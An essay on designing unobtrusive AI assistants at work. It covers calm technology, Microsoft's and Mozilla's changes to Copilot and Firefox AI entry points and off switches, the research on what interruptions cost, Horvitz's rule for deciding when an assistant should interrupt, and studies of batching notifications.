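# Unobtrusive AI assistance in everyday work: design choices and risks

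## What it means for an AI tool to be unobtrusive

An AI assistant at work is a program that drafts, searches, summarises or carries out tasks on a computer. It is usually built on a large language model, a system that learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The familiar kind waits for the user to open a window and type a request. ChatGPT began that way, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Other assistants act without a request. They finish a sentence while the user is still typing, write the minutes of a meeting, or go through the morning's email and answer some of it. Either kind is unobtrusive to the extent that a person can get its help while concentrating on something else.

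An assistant that waits to be asked doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it can still be obtrusive because the user has to notice that AI could help, leave the document, explain the situation in a prompt (the typed request), judge the answer and bring it back to the document. In *The Ambient Revolution*, an essay for the design firm IDEO, Amber Case likens a chatbot that needs detailed prompts every time to a "demanding houseguest". Assistants that act without being asked remove that chore.

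Always-on AI agents were easy to get by December 2026, but use lagged behind. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in September. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers got them on December 2, and according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are on by default for Enterprise customers. Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, by Kemp, reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and 30% used it at least a few times a week, but those figures cover all kinds of AI. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) found that 16% of workers use the agentic tools available to them, and that fewer than 10% could explain even roughly what an agent is. Section sells AI training, so it benefits from finding a shortage of skill, and some people who can't define an agent may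 still be using one.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) also reports 16%, but the match is a coincidence. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 people in 10 countries who already used AI, and 16% were "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step work and also rethink workflows and help set shared AI standards. Neither survey's figure separates agents that start by themselves from agents that someone starts each time. An undated Software Finder survey of 1,000 full-time professionals comes closer to measuring unprompted help for one product, with 19% using AI to take meeting notes. These figures suggest that only a minority used unprompted help, though none of them counts the suggested words that many people see in their email program without having chosen an AI tool.

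*Salience* is how strongly something on a screen or in a room draws attention, whether or not it matters. A red badge announcing a newsletter is highly salient, while a grey log line recording that an agent archived a supplier's final reminder is barely noticeable. *Attention cost* is the time and concentration a tool takes from the user, including the time needed to resume the interrupted task. If a pop-up takes four seconds to read and dismiss, and the writer then needs thirty seconds to get back into the paragraph, the attention cost is thirty-four seconds, most of which would be missed by timing only the reading. A tool with low salience can still have a high attention cost, since faint text that appears two hundred times a day can take more time and concentration than one loud alarm.

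A *proactive* assistant acts or speaks without having been asked at that moment. A *background agent* is an AI system that starts in response to an event, such as a new email, or on a schedule, and works without the user watching. Vendors also call these agents "ambient" or, as in OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, "always-on". Every background agent is proactive, but some proactive assistants work in the user's view, such as those that show suggestions at the cursor.

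### Calm technology

The idea that a machine could inform people without occupying their attention long predates language models. Weiser and Brown (1995), of Xerox PARC, complained that pagers, mobile phones, email and the web bombarded people, and proposed "calm technology" as the alternative. They divided attention into a centre, which holds whatever a person is attending to, and a periphery, which holds what the person is attuned to without explicitly attending to it. A driver normally thinks about the road, the radio or the passenger, but notices an odd engine noise at once because the engine was in the periphery all along.

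They define a calm technology as one that moves easily from the periphery of attention to the centre and back. They give two reasons why this calms people. First, people can keep track of far more things in the periphery than in the centre. Second, people take control of a thing by bringing it into the centre. For example, a reader who has been feeling vaguely tired realises that the sentences are bad and picks up another book.

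One example of unobtrusive technology is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It was eight feet of plastic hanging from a small ceiling motor wired to the office's computer network. Each bit of data that passed made the motor twitch, so the string stirred every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled loudly enough to be heard in nearby offices when it was busy. Nobody had to look at it, but when a web page was slow to load, the string could hint at why.

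In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, the expanded version of their paper, Weiser and Brown write that "the individual, not the environment, must be in charge" of what moves into the centre of attention and what moves out again. They illustrate this with two offices. A window between an office and the hallway lets the person inside notice that colleagues are heading for lunch, or that the same face has peered in three times. An open-plan office supplies the same clues and more, but a visitor hovering by a desk demands a response. To meet Weiser and Brown's condition, a tool must be quiet, and the person must also be able to bring it back into view.

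AI tools have trouble being unobtrusive for a reason Weiser and Brown noted about the network monitors of their day. On-screen symbols need interpretation, so they don't work well in the periphery of attention. Almost everything a language model produces is text, and a person can't read a summary while thinking about something else, the way they can hear an engine. *Peripheral Interaction*, a later paper on the same idea, notes a similar problem with input, since keyboards and touch screens typically require focused attention too.

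Case, who built a set of design principles on the work at Xerox PARC, seems right to object to people who take "calm" to mean "invisible". A video game controller is in the player's hands the whole time, but after some practice the player stops thinking about it. Case's other favourite examples are heating, electricity and wifi, which need attention only when something fails. These carry over to AI less well. People notice when the heating fails because the room gets cold, but an email agent can misfile a message without any obvious sign. Because such a tool can be as quiet when it goes wrong as when it works, the driver's engine would be a poor model for it.

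### Presence, interruptions and the sight of the work

People who ask for a quieter tool may want to remove it from the screen (icons, panels, buttons), stop its interruptions, or hide the steps and decisions behind its output. A design can do any one of these without the others.

Suppose an account manager has a contract up for renewal. She writes to the client with the help of *inline suggestions*, AI-written text that appears at the cursor, usually in grey, for her to accept with a key or ignore. The tool has almost no presence on her screen because it has no panel or icon. But it does interrupt her, since suggestions appear whenever she pauses, and she pauses to think. She can see everything it does, because it only proposes words and she reads them before the client does.

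At ten she has a call with the client. A note-taking program shows a small recording mark during the call and sends her half a page of notes afterwards, so she can listen instead of typing. But she can't see how the program selected what to include. Suppose the client agreed to renew provided the price stayed the same, and the notes record only that the client agreed. This is an *omission*, something the tool left out or failed to report, and because nothing in the notes looks wrong, she has no cue to check them. She was on the call and may remember the condition. A colleague who skipped the call would have only the notes, and in Software Finder's survey 3 in 10 employees admitted to having skipped a meeting on the assumption that AI would cover for them.

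An email agent has gone through a user's forty overnight messages. It answered four, filed thirty and left six for her, with a one-line note saying it had dealt with the rest. It used no panel and sent no notifications, and she knows only that the other thirty-four messages are gone from her inbox. If one of them was from a client's lawyer and contained a changed clause, she probably won't learn of the change until the lawyer mentions it.

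Removing a panel or holding back a notification saves the user's attention and mostly takes away nothing she would have used. Hiding the agent's work also removes information, such as which messages it treated as unimportant and what it promised to whom in her name. The two can overlap. The recording mark on a call takes up screen space, but it is also how the other people on the call learn that a machine is recording them. An *approval prompt*, a request that the user permit an action before the agent takes it, interrupts her and shows her the work at the same time, so switching the prompts off removes both the interruption and her view of the work.

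She delegates so that she doesn't have to see everything. If she reread all forty messages to check on the agent, she'd have been better off without it. Weiser and Brown's condition requires only that she can look at everything, not that she does. A list of the thirty-four messages, one click away, with the originals and the agent's replies, would meet it. If the agent keeps no such record, she has nothing to bring back to the centre of her attention.

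Even with the list, she is worse off than the driver, who has the odd noise as a reason to check the engine. She has to open the list when everything seems fine. People tend to stop making such checks when a tool usually works. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

### Why workers want quieter tools

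Office workers were already interrupted often. Microsoft found in usage data from Microsoft 365, its office software, that a meeting, email or notification interrupts employees every two minutes on average, and 48% of the employees it surveyed called their work chaotic and fragmented. Silicon Canals points out that the two-minute figure draws only on the 20% of users who receive the most messages, and that usage data can't show whether a notification broke anyone's concentration or went unnoticed. The figure is a fair description of that group but probably overstates interruptions for most others, though people often repeat it as if it applied to everyone.

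Microsoft also sells Viva Insights, an assistant meant to protect people's attention, and a study in New Zealand examines what happens when it starts to take up some of that attention. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Can we rely on AI as a work-life coach?* (2023), the software builds a profile of a person's work habits from when they read and send email, then sends advice to their inbox. It also blocks out "focus time" in the calendar, suggests breathing exercises and invites users to log their mood by picking an emoji. Talita Ekandjo's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction In Regulating Productivity And Wellbeing* (2024), studies the software. In *Bridging Minds and Machines*, a conference paper from the same project, Ekandjo, Cranefield and Chiu (2024) drew on 26 interviews, 4 diaries in which workers reflected on their own use, 88 screenshots, and Microsoft's product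 videos and documents.

Some workers in Ekandjo's *Beyond the hype* liked the assistant, calling it a "dashboard" or a "safety net", and a few found that the breathing exercises settled them. But Ekandjo also reports that dealing with the assistant became one more task, that it reached people through so many channels that it could overwhelm them, and that making it useful took time from their work. The focus time often clashed with the job. John, a software developer whose work is mostly collaborative, said "I cannot have any notifications off". Kyle, who manages applications support, never had two free hours to block, and found that people came to the desk when they couldn't get an answer by email.

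Kyle's case shows the limits of quieter software, since the interruptions just came by another route. Workers had a different complaint about the mood feature. They willingly picked the smiling faces but worried about picking the frowning ones, because they weren't sure who might be recording and judging them. The emoji menu took up hardly any attention, but it bothered workers that they couldn't see what happened to their answers, and a less noticeable menu would have made that worse. Ekandjo concludes that workers accept such assistants more readily when they understand them and can decide which data the assistants use.

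Twenty-six interviews about one product can reveal problems but not how often they occur. Viva Insights also mostly advises people about their habits, whereas a background agent does part of the job, and workers might well put up with more from a tool that clears the inbox.

Larger surveys from 2026 only partly support the view that AI is one more source of noise. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Kemp reports for Gallup that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they started using AI at work, but most notice no change in mental effort. This is evidence against both the claim that these tools wear people out and the hope that they give people a rest. It is consistent with people using the time they save on drafting to read and judge what the AI wrote.

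None of these figures directly measures how many workers want quieter tools, but Microsoft's survey of 20,000 AI users offers some evidence on whether they would want the AI's work hidden. When asked which human skills matter more as AI takes on more of the work, 50% named quality control of AI output, the most common answer. And 86% said they treat that output as a starting point and stay responsible for the thinking. Respondents were describing their own good habits to a company that sells AI, so the true share who check is surely lower. But anyone who means to check AI output needs to be able to find it.

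## Where the assistant appears and how it is turned off

People have to find an AI tool before they can use it, check it or get rid of it. Designers use the term *entry point* for a button, menu item, key or gesture that starts a feature. Every entry point takes some attention, and entry points differ in *discoverability*, which is how easily someone who has never heard of a feature comes across it.

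A permanent button is the easiest to find. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a floating button for Copilot, its AI assistant, on the web version of OneDrive, its file storage service. The button was on by default, and Microsoft said it was meant to help people discover Copilot. Microsoft then added another to the window that previews files. *New Copilot button in file previewer for OneDrive and SharePoint* describes this one as a "quick and visible entry point". Each glance at such a button takes almost no time, but the button is there in every preview, including the many in which the reader only wants to look at the file.

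A menu entry takes no attention until someone opens the menu. Then everyone has to read past "Summarize", including people who only want to rename a file. One advantage over a button in a corner is that the user has already picked the file, so they don't need to say which one the request is about. A keyboard shortcut takes up no screen space, which suits people who use the tool every day, but newcomers can't discover it by chance. Some Windows keyboards make it visible with a key marked with the Copilot logo.

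Putting the assistant in a separate window keeps it out of the document, but the user has to copy text back and forth. In the forum thread under stef's *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a user called RJCA, who reads and takes notes from large amounts of web material, complained about having to copy text, extract links or upload content by hand. RJCA gave this as the only reason for not making Firefox the default browser.

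Finally, a tool can show nothing until the user asks. Firefox, for example, can list the key points of a web page when the reader clicks and holds a link to it. Hardly anyone holds down a link to see what happens, so Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has to tell people about such features, sometimes with pop-ups. A hidden feature can therefore interrupt people more than a small button would have.

Where an assistant should appear depends heavily on how often a person uses it, but a vendor has to choose one default for both people who use AI every hour and people who never will. Microsoft spent much of 2026 revising its default.

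### Microsoft's retreat in Windows 11

Microsoft had been adding ways to open Copilot in Windows throughout 2025. In September it put Copilot commands in File Explorer's right-click menu. In November Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that it was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents do much of the work. According to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* (2026), users pushed back, and many wanted Microsoft to work on performance and reliability instead.

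On March 20, 2026, Davuluri wrote in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* that the company was "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool (which takes screenshots), Photos, Widgets (a panel of news and weather) and the text editor Notepad. This promise covers only entry points, so Microsoft could keep it without removing any AI functions.

Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026), published on May 1, reported that the "Ask Copilot" button was gone from two of the four apps, Snipping Tool and Photos. Little is lost, since anyone who has Copilot can still open it and paste in a screenshot, and people who just want to crop a picture no longer have to look at the button.

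In a test version of Notepad from April, Microsoft replaced the Copilot icon with a pen icon and renamed the menu "writing tools", but kept the same AI functions (Windows Central, *Microsoft finally begins removing Copilot from Notepad on Windows 11*). The new name reached ordinary users later that month (Windows Latest, 2026). Microsoft's reason for the new name is fair, because "Writing Tools" describes what the button does, unlike "Copilot". But Microsoft also renamed the settings heading over the off switch from "AI features" to "Advanced features" (Neowin, *Microsoft begins removing Copilot from Windows 11 apps*, 2026). A single switch there still turns the writing tools off, but someone looking through the settings for the word "AI" would now miss it.

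It is less clear what happened to Copilot in Widgets. The May post doesn't mention Copilot there. It describes quieter defaults and fewer notifications, which may well have helped people's concentration more than removing a Copilot button would. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11*, lists Widgets and Notepad among the programs from which Microsoft has removed Copilot, though in Notepad it removed only the name.

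Microsoft's July 31 progress report, *Windows quality* (2026), mentioned AI only to refer back to the May changes. It said that many of the year's improvements, which volunteer testers already had, would start reaching other Windows 11 PCs in the autumn.

In August Microsoft withdrew a more prominent entry point, "Ask Copilot", which let users replace the search box on the Windows taskbar with one that also took questions for Copilot. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reports that only a small group of testers, mostly business customers, had it, and that they got the standard search box back automatically. Microsoft called the change temporary and said it would "incorporate your feedback", without saying what the feedback was. Its other reason was that it was merging its consumer and business Copilot apps, so the box may return in another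 form.

That merger fits a different reading of the year, in which Microsoft was gathering AI into one place. *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) describes the new Copilot as a unified and simplified assistant at the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy. In early September, at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, Microsoft said it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*).

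The October announcement is the best example of how little one can learn by counting buttons. Microsoft said it would remove eight Copilot commands from File Explorer's right-click menu, starting in mid-November and finishing in December. Three of them explained or compared images. The other five could summarise a file, turn it into questions and answers, answer the user's question about it, compare it with other files or extract its text. The menu showed only the commands that suited the file, so nobody saw all eight at once. A screenshot in Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) shows three.

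All eight commands remain in the OneDrive activity center, a panel that lists recent file changes. In File Explorer, a single command, Ask Copilot, replaces them. It opens a Copilot conversation with the file attached and a suggested prompt, which the user edits and sends. The menu is shorter and the command less noticeable, but each use probably takes more attention, because a person who used to pick "Summarize" now gets a new window and a prompt to read. People also can no longer see from the File Explorer menu that Copilot can compare files.

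According to Topedia Blog, the old commands worked only for people with a Copilot Premium licence, and only on files already synchronised with OneDrive. Ask Copilot also works for Basic users and on files stored only on the computer. For these files, Copilot uploads a copy to a folder in the user's OneDrive. The conversation window shows a notice about this, but the menu entry doesn't mention it. A person who right-clicks a contract on the desktop and asks for a summary now has a second copy online, which they may forget about.

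Microsoft retreated on the buttons in Windows, but during the same months it was extending Copilot elsewhere. *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web* describes an updated entry point across OneDrive's web pages and file previews, in public preview from August and due for general release in late December.

### One switch in Firefox

Mozilla faced a similar backlash from many users when its new CEO, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, spoke in interviews about bringing AI into Firefox. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) says that one of his first decisions was therefore to build a switch that turns off all the AI features, and admits that he too "was getting annoyed seeing AI pop up everywhere".

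Firefox 148, which Mozilla scheduled for February 24, 2026, added a settings page called AI controls. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the page covers translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested names and tabs for tab groups, link previews and a sidebar chatbot. Each feature has a drop-down with three settings. "Available" means the user can see the feature but it isn't running. "Enabled" means the user has opted in, and Firefox downloads the required AI model on first use. "Blocked" removes the feature.

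The distinction between Available and Enabled confused several people in the forum thread. One argued that users would think they had already opted in if a feature was available by default. But the distinction is a sensible way to make features discoverable, because people can come across a feature and read what it does before anything runs.

The main switch, "Block AI enhancements", is above the drop-downs. It blocks the current features and any that Mozilla adds later, and stops the pop-ups that promote them. The drop-downs stay active when it is on, which also confused some people because they expected the switch to grey them out. stef, the product manager responsible, kept them active for people who want no AI except, for example, translation. One user asked for this without realising that the switch already allowed it.

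Blocking future features may be the most useful part. A user called Alarm-Siren described hunting after each update for the "badly-named" technical setting that turned off the latest AI feature. Mozilla says the new preferences stay in place across updates, so people who don't want AI no longer have to repeat that search several times a year.

Enzor-DeMeo reports that in the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely with the switch and 3% turned off particular features, most often those that felt like generative AI. He could reasonably take this as a sign that the anger online came from a small minority, but people may also leave a setting alone because they don't know it exists, or because features that are merely "Available" don't bother them. Some of the angriest users had already left, such as the former Mozilla employee who writes at hidde.blog and was using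 a version of Firefox without AI before the switch existed. The switch can also reassure people who never use it, which usage figures don't measure.

### What an off switch turns off

Turning an AI feature "off" can mean hiding it, disabling it or stopping its data collection. Removing the Ask Copilot button from Photos hides one route to Copilot, while Notepad's switch disables the writing tools. The difference matters little for privacy with tools that run only on request, because they send no text anywhere unless the user clicks, but it matters a great deal with tools that collect material all day. Windows Recall, for example, saves regular snapshots of the screen, and hiding its icon wouldn't stop them.

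A user called Apollo_01 asked whether Firefox's "Blocked" setting only switched off an AI feature and left its software on the computer. The reply from stef was that blocking also deletes any model Firefox had downloaded for the feature, clears the user's earlier opt-in and removes the buttons. Another user, TechHorse, asked about records that the AI features might have stored, such as websites visited or the names of tab groups. Stef's list of deletions doesn't include these. Blocking the sidebar chatbot also doesn't delete past conversations, since those went to whichever company runs the chatbot.

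The switch also covers less than its name suggests. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, it excludes websites, search engines and older machine learning used for ranking or personalisation. Extensions that people install in the browser can still use outside AI services. Someone who blocks AI in Firefox and then sees an AI summary at the top of their search results might think the switch is broken, because they don't realise that the search engine wrote the summary.

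One forum user, c0d3h4x0r, proposed that the page start by asking whether AI may collect and use data about the user's browsing, with "no" as the default and the individual features greyed out until the user answers yes. Some features, such as translating a page on the user's own computer, don't need to send data anywhere, so this design would make people agree to more than those features require. It would at least ask about data collection, which many of them were worried about. Another user wanted the page to mark which features run on the computer and which use a remote service, which seems the better idea.

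If only 1% of people ever change a setting, the default matters more than the option to change it. Microsoft's floating OneDrive button appeared for everyone with the right licence. Firefox's features are visible by default but not running. Several forum users wanted "Blocked" as the default, and one suggested asking each person when they first install the browser. That question would take only a few seconds, but many people would answer it before they knew what the features did.

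In the same thread, a user called Signez complained about the screen that asks for confirmation when someone turns blocking on. Signez called it a "scare screen" and a dark pattern, which is a design that steers people away from what they want. A warning is partly justified, because blocking everything also removes the image descriptions that help blind readers. But the choice is easy to undo, and the thread shows how much a second "are you sure?" can annoy people who have already decided.

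### What people do for themselves

In the forum thread, one user was glad of the new page and "quickly disabled all ai features minus the translations". Others, including a retired engineer who had used Firefox since its early days, said they were moving to LibreWolf, a browser built from Firefox's code, because its makers refuse to add AI. These people cared enough to post, so we can't infer from their posts what most users do. But the posts do show that some people want one AI feature and not the others, which a single on/off switch without exceptions wouldn't allow.

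Windows users can take a similar approach, but with less help from a central page. Microsoft announced no single switch for AI across Windows in its three progress posts. Users can turn off AI in Notepad with the switch under "Advanced features". The Ask Copilot command in the right-click menu belongs to the Copilot desktop app, so removing the app removes the command. Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11 KB5127936 update is now available with overhauled context menus*, reports that Microsoft made the right-click menus themselves more customizable in late October.

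On a work computer, an administrator may decide whether the assistant is removed. ITPro reports that a test version of Windows 11 has a policy that lets administrators remove the Copilot app, but only if the employee hasn't used it for 28 days. An employee who opened it once out of curiosity would have to wait four weeks before it could be removed.

A person who wants the help without the clutter can also use Microsoft's consolidation of Copilot by opening it in its own window when they have a question and hiding its other buttons where the settings allow. They lose the convenience of having the file already attached. That is probably an acceptable loss for someone who asks an AI three questions a day, but probably not for someone who asks forty.

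### The case for a visible button

Critics of Copilot buttons have good reasons. Over time, one screen came to have several buttons for the same assistant, and people who never wanted it had to look past them all. Enzor-DeMeo's annoyance is significant because he was in charge of the product.

The argument for keeping AI features visible is that people can't use or refuse what they can't find. A visible button lets users know that a program has an AI feature. Removing the button while leaving the feature running reduces clutter, but it also removes that clue. Notepad's new settings heading has a little of this problem. Someone who objects to AI would have known what to do with a switch under "AI features" but may never look under "Advanced features".

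The control that opens the assistant can be as unobtrusive as the user likes, because someone who can't find it only misses out on some help. But the off switch needs a plain name and should be where people would look for it, because they may look for it only once, when something has gone wrong.

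## Deciding when to interrupt

Designers of an assistant that offers help unasked have to decide when it should interrupt. A warning that a quote contains an old price is useful only before the quote goes out, and even then it's a nuisance if it arrives while the user is halfway through a difficult sentence about something else. Researchers have long treated this decision as a trade-off between the value of the help and the disruption it causes, and they have had more success measuring the disruption.

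### What an interruption costs

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. They asked 25 people to watch screen recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the gaps between steps that most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people described differently. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised short videos and searched for academic publications. At some point a pop-up filled the screen with the first paragraph of a news story, and the student had to choose a title for it before continuing. In the editing task, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was during one.

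Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. They also judged the software more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. But the timing made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or how quickly the students returned to the task window. Sixteen people are too few to reveal small differences, and the log recorded only whole seconds. The set-up may also have inflated the annoyance, because the pop-up covered the video while the narration continued, and many students turned the sound down until they had dealt with the pop-up.

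People can also return to a window without recovering their train of thought. *Souffleur*, a 2026 paper on displays for voice conversations, says the usual explanation is that a goal fades from memory while attention is elsewhere, and the person has to recall it, which is easier with a cue such as a half-typed sentence. The paper also cites evidence that people finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. If so, measuring only completion time misses much of the harm, which fits what Adamczyk and Bailey found.

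Software developers can take a long time to recover from an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues that put recovery at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. The difference is plausible because architecture and security work requires a person to keep many connected facts in mind. These figures shouldn't be applied to every notification, since a pop-up that someone dismisses in four seconds probably doesn't take an hour to recover from.

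The kind of work also affects how stressful an interruption is. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues used wearable sensors and found that interruptions caused more stress while people were writing code than during other tasks. The more dominant on-screen interruptions also made people slower to understand code.

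People also interrupt themselves. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) analysed 4,910 recorded tasks of 17 professional developers, and Bui and Evangelopoulos read it as showing that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than external ones. This is a problem for very quiet tools, because if a background agent never reports that it has finished, its user may keep stopping work to check.

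### Horvitz's rule

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned the trade-off into a rule. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* is about software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Its example is LookOut, a program that examined each email a person opened in Outlook and offered to add any meeting mentioned in the email to the calendar.

There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either speaks or stays silent. Horvitz gives each outcome a score, but only two differences between the scores matter. When the user wants help, speaking is better than silence by some amount B, the benefit of a wanted interruption. When the user doesn't, silence is better than speaking by some amount C, the cost of an unwanted one. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, given what the program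 can observe. Speaking then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + B) > C, and dividing by C + B gives the rule:

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose an assistant could offer last quarter's sales figures to someone writing a report. An unwanted offer wastes 2 minutes of the writer's time, and a wanted one saves 6. The assistant should speak if the chance that the writer wants the figures is greater than 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the offers save no time on average, because three unwanted offers waste 6 minutes for every wanted offer that saves 6.

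Now suppose the writer is concentrating deeply and an unwanted offer would waste 10 minutes. The threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 6) = 0.625, so the offer with a 40% chance of being useful is no longer worth making.

Horvitz gives other reasons the threshold might move. A hurried person loses more when help doesn't come, which raises B. If B were 14 minutes and C were 2 minutes, a chance of one in eight would be enough. A larger screen lowers C, because an unwanted calendar window no longer has to cover what the person is reading.

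A program can also ask. Asking "Shall I open your calendar?" annoys people less than opening a calendar they didn't want, but it helps a little less than opening the calendar for someone who did. Suppose that, in the sales example, a question wastes half a minute if the writer doesn't want the figures and saves 5 minutes if the writer does. Asking is better than staying silent when p, the probability that the writer wants the figures, exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 0.09. Compared with asking, showing the figures straight away saves one more minute when they are wanted and wastes another minute and a half when they aren't, so it is better only when p exceeds 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between about 9% and 60%. Approval prompts are also questions, but their main benefit is preventing harmful actions.

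LookOut estimated p from the text of the email, using a classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. It also delayed its offer, based on the team's measurements of how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. That time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. If a user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could adjust the scores or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz doesn't report a trial of whether LookOut saved users time, so the paper supports the logic of the rule better than its practical benefit.

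### The Office Assistant

The best-known example of a badly judged interruption is Microsoft's Office Assistant. This animated character, usually a paperclip that people called Clippy, offered help based on what someone was doing in Word. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the first proactive assistants and calls the experience of using it "less than ideal".

The rule helps to explain the failure. Most people who start a letter know how to write one, so p was low. The help was general advice or a template, so B was small. A character moving on the screen draws attention from someone composing a sentence, so C was fairly high for such a minor offer. If the advice would have saved a minute and the distraction would have wasted half a minute, the character should have appeared only when there was at least a one-in-three chance that the person wanted it.

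Microsoft's researchers knew that users' needs are hard to guess. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described probability models for inferring a software user's needs from their background, actions and queries. Horvitz's 1999 paper listed common faults in software agents, including poor guesses about the user's goals, bad timing, too little thought about the drawbacks of acting and too few ways for the user to steer. The list fits the Office Assistant well, though the paper doesn't name it.

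Chen and colleagues argue that many earlier assistants disappointed people because they relied on preset messages or simple models, and that large language models can do better. Better models should raise B, since their help will more often be worth having, and they may also raise p. But they don't lower C, because even a good suggestion interrupts a person who didn't want one.

### Waiting for a better moment

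Horvitz's formula compares speaking now with not speaking, but the assistant could also wait to speak until a *breakpoint*, a natural pause between two pieces of work, when an interruption is less disruptive. The writer in the earlier example might be 40% likely to want the sales figures. During deep concentration the threshold is 62.5%, so the assistant stays quiet. When the writer finishes the section and saves the file, C drops to 2 minutes and the threshold drops to 25%, so the assistant can make the offer.

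There is good evidence for interrupting people at breakpoints, the boundaries between tasks. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that interruptions at these points reliably disrupt people less than interruptions in the middle of a subtask. Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest that this is because a person's mental resources are briefly free between tasks. Studies covered by the survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) differ somewhat on which breakpoint is best. In one, people minded interruptions less after completing the main task, and in another they minded them less at its beginning.

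Software has more trouble finding breakpoints than people do. In Adamczyk and Bailey's study, an experimenter watched the student's screen and sent the pop-up by hand. A program can detect that someone has sent an email, closed a file or run a test, which are fairly reliable signs of a breakpoint. A pause in typing is much less reliable, because the account manager who pauses while writing to her client may have finished a thought or be in the middle of one.

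Some messages can't wait indefinitely, so a designer can limit how long the system holds them. The survey reports that in one study users went from busy to free in about two minutes, which suggests that a limit of a few minutes would often be enough to reach a better moment. Adamczyk and Bailey proposed a similar limit that depends on the message.

At the limit, what the assistant does should depend on the purpose of the message. If a meeting has moved to two o'clock and it's ten to two, the assistant should interrupt even if the user is mid-sentence. An optional suggestion can expire. Suppose the sales figures lose one minute of their value for each minute of waiting, because the writer is finding them without help. After two minutes B is 4, so the threshold at a breakpoint is 2 / (2 + 4), or about 33%, and an offer with a 40% chance is still worthwhile. After three minutes B is 3 and the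 threshold is exactly 40%, so the assistant should drop the offer if it has to wait any longer.

Another approach is to deliver messages in batches at fixed times. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested this in 2017 on 237 smartphone users in India, most of whom had jobs (*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*). After a week of normal use, an app gave each person one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, a batch every hour, three batches a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or none at all. Everyone could still open any app to check for messages. Each evening participants answered questions about their day.

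People who got their notifications in three batches a day did better than those with normal notifications on most of the measures that changed. They found it easier to concentrate, rated their stress lower (2.42 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale) and their productivity higher (4.94 against 4.37), and unlocked their phones about a third less often. The paper's abstract mistakenly lists "lower productivity" among the results, but the productivity ratings were higher, and the researchers' later summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, also reports an improvement. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but did little else. Perhaps an hour is too short for people to stop expecting the next batch.

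Participants whose notifications were switched off altogether felt the least interrupted, but they didn't concentrate better than people with normal notifications, and they were more anxious and more afraid of missing something important. The researchers suggest that worrying about missed messages took up the attention freed by having fewer interruptions. This seems plausible, and it matches the earlier point about agents that never report. The three-batch group also worried more about missing notifications, but it wasn't noticeably more anxious.

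The trial randomly assigned people to schedules, which makes it stronger than most studies in this area. But nearly all its measures were people's own ratings, it lasted only two weeks, and it excluded another 108 people who answered too few surveys. It also covered phones, not work software. The evidence on batching work email is mixed, according to *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, a study at a Dutch financial company.

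Fitz and colleagues note that their app treated all notifications alike, though some matter more than others. This is a serious limitation at work. If a lawyer sends a changed contract clause at 9:05, a user with three batches a day won't hear about it until 3 pm. A sensible design would batch routine messages and let urgent ones through, but the software would need to recognise which are urgent.

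### Estimating whether help is wanted

Using the threshold requires an estimate of p. Inline code suggestions are convenient for studying how to estimate p, because there is a record of whether the developer accepted each one.

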